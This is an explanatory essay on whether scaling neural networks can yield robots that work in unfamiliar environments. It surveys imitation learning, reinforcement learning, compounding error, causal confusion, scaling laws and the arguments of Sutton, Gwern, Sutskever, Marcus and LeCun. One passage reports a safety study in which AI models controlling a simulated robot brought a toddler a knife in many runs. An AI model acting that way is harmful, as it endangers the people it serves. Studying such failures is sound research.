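# Can scaling alone produce AI that works in any environment, or are new ideas needed?

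## What the question asks

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means making a neural network larger, training it on more data and using more computation to do so. Systems built this way now write software and do advanced mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether more scaling will also produce a generally competent robot that works in places it has never seen, or whether that requires ideas nobody has had yet.

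In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence had a robot make espresso drinks on a professional machine from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night. According to the company's *π\*0.6* (2025), people first demonstrated the job, then took over the controls when the robot made mistakes, and also let it practise alone. Suppose the same robot had to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, where the coffee maker is a different make, the cups are behind one of several cupboard doors, and the sink is full of washing-up. Most adults would manage. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, predicted in 2007 that robots would never make a cup of coffee, and Gunz (2026), in *The robot coffee test*, recalls the remark alongside the ease with which a person works an unfamiliar machine. The espresso robot disproves the prediction as worded, but it doesn't settle whether a robot could make coffee in a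 stranger's kitchen.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, that set how strongly each unit in the network acts on the next. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. During training, a program feeds the network an input, compares the output with the correct answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. Each step of this procedure, called *gradient descent*, replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, L(θ) is the error, ∇L(θ) is the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, and η is a small step size. *Compute* is the total arithmetic done in training, so it grows with the size of the network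 and the amount of data.

With text, the correct answers take almost no work to collect. The network sees the first part of a passage and predicts what comes next, which the passage already contains. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), as Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot*. A robot needs recordings of somebody doing the task. Often a person steers the robot by remote control (*teleoperation*) while the machine logs its camera images and its own position. The network then sees one moment of the recording and predicts the movement that followed. Training a model to copy recorded actions is called *imitation learning*, and the distance between the predicted and the recorded movement is the *next-action error*. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a network that takes in images and instructions and outputs robot movements.

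*Reinforcement learning* (RL) does not need a recorded answer. The robot tries the task, a person or a program scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to good outcomes more likely. Identifying those actions can be difficult. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that fails to insert a portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) into the machine because it gripped it at a bad angle earlier. The company trained a second model to estimate, at any point in an attempt, how many steps remain until success. Movements that improved the estimate were labeled good, and those that worsened it were labeled bad. The VLA trained on both kinds and was then instructed to produce good movements when doing the task. On espresso making, this practice and the human corrections together more than doubled both the success rate and the number of successes per hour.

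### New places, new tasks and reliability

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it meets in use. The stranger's kitchen is an obvious case, but a shift can also arise in the kitchen where the robot trained. If a robot that learned by imitation places its gripper slightly wrong, it ends up in a position a little unlike any in its recordings, where it is more likely to make another, bigger mistake. Physical Intelligence says these compounding errors are why VLAs that learn only by imitation soon succeed some of the time but are very hard to get to succeed every time.

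A system is *environment-robust* if it keeps working when the place, the objects, the lighting, the robot's body or the details of the task differ from those in training. Factory robots often don't need this because engineers keep their surroundings fixed. Robots struggle in dynamic, unpredictable places, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines*.

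News of robot progress often treats working in new places, doing new tasks and working reliably as one achievement, but a robot can manage one of these without the others. In September 2026 Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, tested its network Helix 2.5 in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where the company had collected no data. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. It succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to a Chinese press report, 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure described the result as *zero-shot*, a term for attempts with no training on the new case. The homes and objects were new, but Helix 2.5 had trained on all three chores with data from other sites, according to another Chinese report, 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The scoring was strict (every one of 13 to 15 toys had to reach the basket, and a single safety intervention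 by a human counted as failure), so 56% is a better result than it sounds. It is still evidence only about working in new places, and few householders would call that success rate reliable.

In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence reports training its existing robot model further on household challenges proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, including turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. Most tasks required under nine hours of new recordings. The average success rate was 52%. A standard vision-language model, which handles images and text but had no broad robot training, received the same further training and succeeded at none of the tasks. The trial provides evidence about how much new data a model with broad robot training needs to learn a new chore. It was not zero-shot with respect to the task, since each chore had its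 own recordings.

In January 2026, Figure showed an earlier network, Helix 02, emptying and reloading a dishwasher in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). If each action succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, and the robot could not recover from a mistake, the whole sequence would succeed 0.99^61 ≈ 54% of the time. To get the sequence to 90%, each action would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. Real robots can retry, but their errors also compound, so these numbers are only a guide. Still, they suggest why one successful run on film is weak evidence that a machine is dependable.

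### Three readings of "scaling alone"

People who argue about whether scaling alone is enough often mean different things by "alone". On the *strict reading*, the architecture (the layout of the network), the training objective and the kind of data all stay the same, and only the size of the model and the amount of data grow. The standard example is a larger language model trained on more internet text, and the robot equivalent would be a larger vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on more hours of the same sort of teleoperation. The strict reading does not allow a switch from text to data on physical tasks, and Physical Intelligence thinks text could not teach those tasks anyway. Nobody posts instructions for how to move an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and no one can put it into words.

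The *middle reading* also allows new sources of data and routine engineering, but no new learning principle. A language model further trained on video of robots at work would qualify. Figure's *Project Go-Big*, in which a humanoid learned to navigate from human video with no robot data, would roughly qualify too. But the boundary is blurry. Physical Intelligence compared π0, its first general robot model, to a language model because it was trained on broad and diverse data, yet called for a new approach to AI in the same announcement. A later version adds a component called an "action expert" to a vision-language model of 5 billion parameters. Reasonable people will disagree about whether such a component is routine engineering or a new architecture, and some of the disagreement about scaling is only about how to classify such cases.

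The *broad reading* includes any method by which large networks learn from data or experience through gradient descent. Training a language model by RL falls under it. After initial training on text, the model attempts coding or mathematics problems that a program can check, and its parameters are adjusted according to whether it passes or fails. Transformer credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. The objective has changed from predicting text to getting answers right, so a strict reader would no longer call it scaling alone. The espresso robot's practice falls under the broad reading for the same reason.

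On any of these readings, the alternative to scaling is a *conceptual advance*, meaning a new learning principle, objective or architecture that more resources would not have supplied. Some well-known disagreements shrink once the readings are distinguished. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). LeCun's alternative predicts abstract summaries of a scene rather than words. It would be a conceptual advance on the strict and middle readings, but the broad reading counts it as scaling because it is still a large network that learns from data. The same is largely true of the approach taken by David Silver, who led RL research at Google DeepMind and has since founded a company to train models from experience without human data. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, wants to join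 language models to symbolic procedures, which manipulate explicit concepts, and so disputes that scaling is enough even on the broad reading.

On the other side, the essayist Gwern's 2020 "scaling hypothesis", in the passage Potter quotes, concerns simple learning algorithms applied to "diverse experiences". This is much broader than training on more text, so LeCun and Gwern could both be right.

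### Moravec's paradox, and why robots are a hard test

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to get computers to show "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This observation is called *Moravec's paradox*. Moravec (1991) illustrated it with chess in *The Universal Robot*. Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's hundred best players when somebody typed in the moves, but roboticists had only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces. Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to become superbly good at seeing and moving, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred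 thousand years old, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. A robot folding a single towel was still news in December 2026, when DeGeurin (2026) reported it in *Robots are finally folding towels*.

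The paradox may not be a law. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that nobody has ever tested it. He says researchers discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, but ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Object recognition was a stock example of the paradox until deep learning made it much easier for machines around 2012, and Narayanan sees no reason why the same could not happen in robotics. This seems right as a warning against forecasting from the paradox, but it doesn't change the observation that robots lag behind.

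Moravec did not see the paradox as a case against scaling either. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware. The 1991 essay has a version of the stranger's kitchen, in which a first-generation household robot bangs its elbow on a cupboard while chopping beef. The owner has to find another place for it to work or ask the manufacturer for a fix. Moravec expected later generations to learn to avoid the cupboard, but they would have new kinds of software as well as more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much each would contribute. Physical Intelligence interprets the paradox as a problem of missing data, and holds that machines can learn skills people cannot program once recordings of those skills exist.

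Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that there were around 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. Potter finds no equivalent public stock of data for robots. Each hour of teleoperation requires a robot and a human operator. An operator can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026).

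A robot also has to act in real time, unlike a chatbot, because a towel it is holding keeps slipping while the network computes. Spreading peanut butter or peeling an orange takes a delicate balance of forces, which a camera does not measure directly. The lack of force sensing may matter less than it seems, though. Holson designed the household challenges partly to defeat robots that rely on vision, but Physical Intelligence's robots managed without force sensing, and he told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" them.

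Mistakes are also more serious in the physical world. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models control of a simulated robot in everyday situations that the same models handled well as written hypotheticals. The models often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of the smaller ones brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but a physical robot could not undo such an error.

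### What each side would have to show

No person can work in literally any environment, so a fairer standard is whether AI can do a job in all the ordinary places where a competent adult could, without data collected there beforehand.

Someone who holds that scaling is enough has to specify a reading of the question, then show that success in unfamiliar places keeps rising as model size, data and compute grow, without any other change that reading forbids. Falling next-action error alone would not be enough evidence, because a small error at the wrong moment can ruin a task. The trend would also have to reach a useful level of reliability at an affordable cost. If it predicted success only after a thousand years of teleoperation, scaling would be sufficient in principle but useless in practice, and both sides would probably say the result supported them.

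The failures of present robots are not enough to show that new ideas are necessary, since a larger model may succeed where a smaller one fails. Better evidence would be performance that levels off well short of usefulness while resources keep growing, or a new method that beats existing ones in unfamiliar places with equal data and compute. If that method were another large network trained by gradient descent, its success would count only against the strict and middle readings. Refuting the broad reading would require showing that large networks fall short however they are trained, and that something outside gradient descent makes up the shortfall.

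## Arguments from principle on both sides

People argued about scaling long before anyone could test it on robots, and many of their arguments still start from general claims about how machines learn. Such arguments can help identify which failures more data should fix and which it might not, but they can't establish how well a robot will do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for scaling comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that as the price of computation falls, massively more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Historically, he says, researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but later plateaued and could even hold progress back.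 The breakthrough eventually came from a general method that improves with more computation. Sutton concludes that researchers should work on such methods instead of building in what they already know. He names two that seem to scale without limit: search, which means trying many possible courses of action and keeping the best, and learning.

He gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems with hand-coded knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, researchers replaced hand-designed edge and shape detectors with neural networks.

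Sutton chose these cases because they fit his argument, so they can't show how often the opposite happened. Even if he is right about the history, it supports a broad class of methods rather than any particular one. In a 2026 conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. A new idea that scales with computation could therefore be the next example of the bitter lesson.

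In *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week that people had designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton had already granted something like this when he wrote that vision networks still use convolution (one small filter that sweeps the whole image) and certain invariances. Sutton's lesson leaves open how much structure a designer may build in before it counts as human knowledge. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), smooth scaling appeared only after research had eased a series of bottlenecks.

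The lesson is also harder to apply to robots. Cheaper chips do not make an hour of teleoperation cheaper. A chess program can search because the rules specify exactly what each move does, but nobody has written comparable rules for what a robot's actions do in a kitchen.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, robotics researcher Kyle Vedder expects robotics to follow the same path as language models. He describes the field as "science rich and data poor", and proposes training robots to imitate people on a large scale, then training them by RL in conventional simulators. Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed reject simulators that people build. They argue that any simulation is tiny compared with the world, and that a person has to notice and fix its errors, so human expertise stays the bottleneck. When their interviewer objected that newer self-driving companies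 train mainly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it took to build such a simulator. Vedder and Sutton both appeal to the bitter lesson, but it doesn't settle their disagreement.

### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern (2020) went further than Sutton in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. In the strong form of the hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. In the weak form, which the essay attributes to DeepMind at the time, researchers still have to invent the right algorithms one at a time, much as if they were copying a brain module by module, and can then scale each one.

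Gwern argues for the strong form from what prediction requires. People's writing depends on logic, on cause and effect, and on the fact that objects still exist when nobody is looking. A network that predicts text learns the easy regularities first, so its remaining errors increasingly involve things it would have to understand. If the data are varied enough, the network doesn't have the capacity to remove those errors by memorising passages, so it has to learn general rules to keep improving.

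The error here is the average number of bits per character,

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where N is the number of characters and p is the probability the network gave to the character that actually came next. A network that guesses at random scores 8 bits. In Gwern's rough figures, learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and people score about 0.7. Much of what anyone would call understanding lies in the last small differences. Gwern's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A network that guesses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit, which over the sentence's 73 characters is only 0.014 bits per character. Next-action error has the same problem, because closing a gripper a moment too early barely changes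 the average.

Gwern describes neural networks as "lazy" because they memorise, or rely on superficial features, until the data become too varied for that to work. In CoinRun, a video game whose levels are generated by a program, agents that trained on hundreds of levels got worse at other levels. With thousands of levels, they began to solve ones they had never seen. This is encouraging for robotics, since a new level is a little like a new home. But a program can generate levels at almost no cost, whereas somebody has to find and record each new home.

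The argument is weakest where it moves from what perfect prediction would require to what training produces. Gwern saw this too, and thought the argument felt like a magic trick. The necessary text might not exist, the network might need to be impossibly large, or it might keep learning facts without ever learning the rules behind them. Because of GPT-3, Gwern concluded that these worries were mistaken in the case of language.

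Experiments on what networks learn have had more mixed results, as Transformer reports. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board in its internal activity, although it had never been given the board or the rules. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks that gave almost flawless driving directions in New York, yet the map those networks implied was full of impossible streets. Closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Networks trained on random wanderings instead of shortest routes were more accurate on detours, which supports Gwern's point about variety. Still, low error on ordinary journeys was a poor predictor of accuracy on unusual ones.

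For robots, the argument works only if predicting the training data well requires physical skill. Predicting text requires little physical skill, and predicting robot recordings requires only the skill needed in the situations somebody recorded.

### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton himself calls language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. He explained why in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that an agent needs a goal because without one no action is better than another. A language model, he says, learns what a person said in some situation but not whether saying it worked. Once people start using the model, nothing that happens changes its parameters. Sutton's *big world hypothesis* is that the world is so much bigger than any agent that nobody could teach the agent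 everything in advance. He concludes that an intelligent machine has to keep learning from its own actions and their results.

A stranger's kitchen seems to be the sort of place he has in mind. Javed also cites people who lose the internal sense of their body's position. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to by looking at their feet.

Patel asked why an AI couldn't start as a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get attached to it and lose to those whose methods scale. He was predicting how researchers will behave, not identifying a limit on what networks can learn. Physical Intelligence's espresso robot has already learned in both ways, first by copying people and then by practising.

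Some human knowledge may also be unavoidable. Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that Sutton's analogy with games fits language badly, because human knowledge is a large part of what a language model has to capture. Household work falls between games and language, because a robot can learn how a hinge behaves by pulling on the door but can't learn what a particular family means by "tidy" that way.

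Sutton also argues that no animal learns from examples of correct muscle movements, because nobody can supply them. Robots can be given such examples through teleoperation, which records commands for the robot's own body. Video of people lacks these commands. Javed points out that if he moved his tongue exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound. A robot that copies human video has the same problem, because its body differs from a person's.

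A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* partly answered the objection about frozen weights by arguing that a whole system can keep learning even if its language model does not. For example, a household robot could store a note about where the cups are. It is less clear that notes would help it adjust to a worn gripper, but Gwern cites Dactyl, a robot hand trained on millions of randomised variations. As the hand moved, its network estimated how it was behaving and stored this in its short-term state, without changing its weights.

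Updating the weights after every experience is harder. A network that trains on one new example at a time tends to overwrite what it learned before (*catastrophic forgetting*). Ordinary gradient descent uses one step size, η, for the whole network. Sutton and Javed want each parameter to have its own learned step size, so that θᵢ becomes θᵢ − ηᵢ ∂L/∂θᵢ and most parameters barely move on each new example. They also want to keep adding new units with random weights. Javed doubts that anyone could retrofit this to an existing model, so a developer would have to train a new one from scratch.

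Sutton has a commercial interest in the outcome, as do the companies that sell language models. He left the company Keen in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time, Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. According to 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he acknowledged that month that nobody can yet build OaK, his proposed agent design, and that general intelligence might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

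### Sutskever and Marcus on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company SSI, made a different argument in a November 2025 interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, with some sense of how well they are doing even without a teacher's feedback. Evolution might explain this for old skills such as seeing and moving, but people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and their ancestors had no use for either. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning, in addition to useful abilities inherited through evolution, and that researchers have yet to find or apply some machine-learning principle. He doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and thinks the field has moved from an "age of scaling"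 back to an "age of research".

This argument is weakest for robots. Sutskever grants that evolution may have given people an "unbelievable prior" for locomotion, and perhaps a similar one for vision. If so, a robot may need a comparable prior more than a better learning rule, and broad pretraining might supply that prior. Still, he thinks that training a robot in the real world to pick up a new skill as quickly as a person is "very out of reach". He also says human neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, in which case scale would explain part of the gap. He declined to describe the principle he has in mind, so nobody outside his company can assess it.

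The psychologist Gary Marcus argues in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) and *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that neural networks do well on cases that lie between their training examples but badly on cases outside them. People can handle those cases, he says, because they can apply a rule to anything, including things they have never encountered. He concludes that AI needs symbols, meaning explicit variables and operations on them, alongside neural networks.

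In one of his demonstrations, a simple network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, so the last digit is always 0. It then copies new even numbers correctly, but given 1111, it outputs 1110. This happens because gradient descent changes the weight from input i to output j in proportion to δⱼxᵢ, where xᵢ is the input and δⱼ is the error at the output. If xᵢ is 0 in every example, as it is for the last digit, the weight never changes. The correct output for that digit is also 0 in every example.

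One reply is to add odd numbers to the training data. A designer could also make the network use the same weights at every position, so that it copies the last digit like any other. The original training set fits both "copy everything" and "copy everything but end in 0", so no learner could be certain which rule was meant. People prefer the first because of what they already know, and a network with broad pretraining might too. Language models now do advanced mathematics, which is evidence against the view that networks can't handle variables at all. But Marcus's objection could still apply to something like an unfamiliar cupboard latch, if nobody has recorded data on anything similar.

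Sutton told Patel something similar. He said that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but that nothing in the algorithm favours a solution that will also work elsewhere. When networks do generalise, he thinks it is because researchers adjusted them until they did. His claim about the algorithm is too strong, because in a simple linear network whose weights start at zero, gradient descent is known to settle on the smallest weights that fit the data. Gwern suggests that large networks are similarly biased towards simple solutions. In Marcus's example, however, the smallest weights give 1110, so a network biased towards simple solutions can still generalise differently from a person.

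### LeCun on predicting every detail

Yann LeCun objects to training a model to predict every detail of its input. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he points out that much of what a camera records is unpredictable and doesn't matter. On a road lined with trees, for example, a model that has to predict every pixel of the next frame must either use its capacity on individual leaves or average over all the ways they might move, which produces a blur. A driver needs to know only that the trees will stay where they are. LeCun's proposed design, JEPA, therefore predicts abstract summaries instead of pixels.

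Today's video generators avoid blur by producing one possible future at a time instead of an average, but their videos can still be physically wrong. According to Transformer, World Labs, which makes such generators, wrote that they capture "what a viewer would see, not what is". The rest of LeCun's argument is largely a claim about efficiency, which has to be settled by experiments. It also applies more to *world models*, which predict what will happen next, than to VLAs.

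LeCun has argued in talks that errors compound in language models. If each word has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and no later word can bring it back, an answer of n words stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. But language models do produce long proofs and programs, so these assumptions can't always hold. One reason is that a model can abandon a bad approach halfway through and start again. Robotics has an older and more careful version of the same argument.

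### Compounding error

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how badly an imitating robot's small mistakes can compound. Suppose a task takes T steps, and that in the situations the demonstrator visits, the model chooses a different action with probability ε. Each step off course costs at most 1. A mistake at step t can spoil that step and all those after it, T − t + 1 in total. Adding this up over the whole task gives at most

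ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

The loss therefore grows with the square of the task's length, T. Ross and Bagnell bound it at T²ε above the demonstrator's. If a mistake at one step had no effect on the next, the extra loss would be only Tε.

A model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step has a 0.999^1000 ≈ 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. If it can never recover from a mistake, it will spend about 368 of those steps off course on average. Over 100 steps the average is about 5, so a task ten times as long has about 75 times as many steps off course. A model that recovered immediately would spend about one step in 1,000 off course.

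The bound describes the worst case. At fifty commands a second, 1,000 steps take twenty seconds, but robots that learned mainly by imitation can work for minutes, so most of their small errors can't make the task fail.

One remedy is to record recoveries. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger, in which the robot acts, a person labels what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the model trains on the original data plus these labels. If a single mistake adds at most u to the cost of finishing the task when the demonstrator takes over, the extra cost falls to roughly uTε, which grows only in proportion to T. The human corrections to the espresso robot served the same purpose. Vedder thinks having people do this for every new task is untenable, which is one reason he expects RL to take over.

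Another remedy is to have the model predict many future movements at once, in chunks, as Tony Zhao and colleagues did in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023). A robot that carries out chunks of 100 makes only ten decisions in a task of 1,000 steps. In their comparison, the average success rate rose from 1% with single steps to 44% with chunks of 100. But a robot committed to a long chunk reacts late if the towel slips.

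Later theory weakens the argument further. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra (2024) measured error over whole attempts instead of single steps. They showed that if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the model's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most about R log|Π| / n, where R is the largest total reward for the task, |Π| is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) the model could learn, and n is the number of demonstrations. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this limit doesn't depend on the length of the task, as long as one policy serves for every step and longer tasks don't require a larger set of policies.

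That result assumes that the set of candidates includes the demonstrator's own policy, and it depends on a kind of training that suits discrete choices better than continuous movement. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that simple imitators of smooth movements can suffer errors that grow exponentially with task length, even in systems that naturally damp out disturbances. It also found that chunking and more complex policies can help. The theory is unsettled, and none of these results covers a new environment, such as a stranger's kitchen, because they all assume that the robot works in the same environment as the demonstrator.

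### Causal confusion

An imitator can also copy the right actions for the wrong reasons. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine (2019) called this *causal confusion*. In their example, a model learns to drive from recordings that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking very well, so the model may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians.

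Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes ten times, for ten frames each. The light comes on one frame after braking starts and turns off one frame after it stops. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong for one frame when braking starts and one frame when it stops, so it matches the driver in 980 of the 1,000 frames, or 98%. When the model drives by this rule, the light is off at first, so the model never brakes and the light never comes on.

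More of the same data would not help much, because the rule would still score 98% on a million frames recorded in the same way. On Gwern's account of lazy networks, the remaining 2% should eventually lead a large network to detect the pedestrian, because only the pedestrian explains when braking begins. That might happen, but the shortcut is much easier to learn and leaves little error to drive further improvement. De Haan and colleagues found that giving an imitator more information could make it perform worse.

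The confusion is easier to remove when the model can act and get feedback on the result. If the car drives towards a pedestrian with its light off and a person brakes, the new recording contradicts the shortcut. RL works similarly, because a policy that never brakes scores badly. Vedder describes a related failure in early chatbots, which treated their own earlier mistakes as evidence, and says that RL has mostly eliminated it. More varied recordings, for instance from cars with broken brake lights, would also help if the designers knew which cue to vary, but they often won't know this for a stranger's kitchen.

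### Which readings the arguments affect

Compounding error and causal confusion are mainly objections to the strict reading, because both are most serious when a model trains only on recordings of other people's successful attempts. Training on corrections of the robot's own mistakes, which the middle reading allows, eases both problems. So does practice by RL, which the broad reading allows.

Like LeCun's proposal, Sutskever's argument and Sutton's point about frozen weights count against the middle reading, because they call for a new principle or a new way of updating a network. They count little against the broad reading. When Patel mentioned doubts about whether networks could learn to judge their own progress on long problems, Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning". Sutton's proposal to keep adding random units goes slightly beyond gradient descent, but gradient descent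 would still determine which units prove useful.

Marcus's argument counts against all three readings because it concerns what networks do outside their training data, regardless of their size or what they learn from. Sutton's claim that gradient descent has no tendency to generalise well also counts against all three.

On the other side, the bitter lesson supports only the broad reading, and it doesn't favour gradient descent over other kinds of learning. Gwern's argument supports the strict reading for text, but for robots it supports the middle reading at best, unless teleoperation alone can provide experience as varied as the homes where they will have to work.

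## What scaling has done for models without bodies

Language models are the best test of Gwern's argument, because developers have enlarged them further than any other kind of network and measured the results. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as its size, training data and compute increase. A *scaling law* is a formula fitted to such a curve. Developers can fit one to the results of many small models and use it to estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before training it.

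### The Chinchilla formula

Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. That advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Kaplan's group had given all its models the same training length and the same schedule for shrinking the step size, which made training on less data look worse than it is. The formula Hoffmann's group fitted is

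L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the average error per token, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra error due to the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error due to limited training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND.

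The group tested its conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times larger but was trained on a quarter of the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and scored more than 7 points higher on a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. Lower error on text brought broad improvements without any change in the kind of data or the objective.

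The published constants were a little off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original graphs and fitted the formula again. They found that the original constants suffered from rounding, and that the fitting program had stopped too early, which one of Hoffmann's lead co-authors confirmed. The original formula called for about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla itself had used 20. The corrected one agrees with Chinchilla:

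L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For Chinchilla this gives 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974. With ten times as much compute, a developer could increase N and D by the same factor, to 221 billion and 4.4 trillion. The predicted error would then be 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 ≈ 1.921, a drop of 0.053, or less than 3%. An error of 1.974 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between 7.2 equally likely tokens, and an error of 1.921 to choosing between 6.8. Another tenfold increase in compute would lower the predicted error by only 0.035.

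Those gains look small because most of the error is E, which no model can remove. The avoidable part falls by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. With the original constants, Chinchilla's avoidable error would have been 0.227, so the corrected constants also leave less to gain from scaling than the 2022 paper implied.

Under the formula, if D stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large network couldn't get its loss below 1.892. Scaling up a robot model without more recordings would run into the same kind of lower limit, though the constants for robots are different.

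Extrapolating from smooth scaling curves is riskier than it looks. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fits Hoffmann's original data well, but predicts the error of larger models less accurately the more their compute exceeds that of the models it was fitted to. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers also often train small models on far more than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run.

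### What the curve leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of L would not show what a model can do. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and is useless unless every token is right. If a model gets each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 95% per token, it succeeds 60% of the time. Someone who looked only at finished answers would see an ability appear rather abruptly, even though accuracy per token had improved gradually. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument and shows that some apparent jumps disappear when researchers give partial credit.

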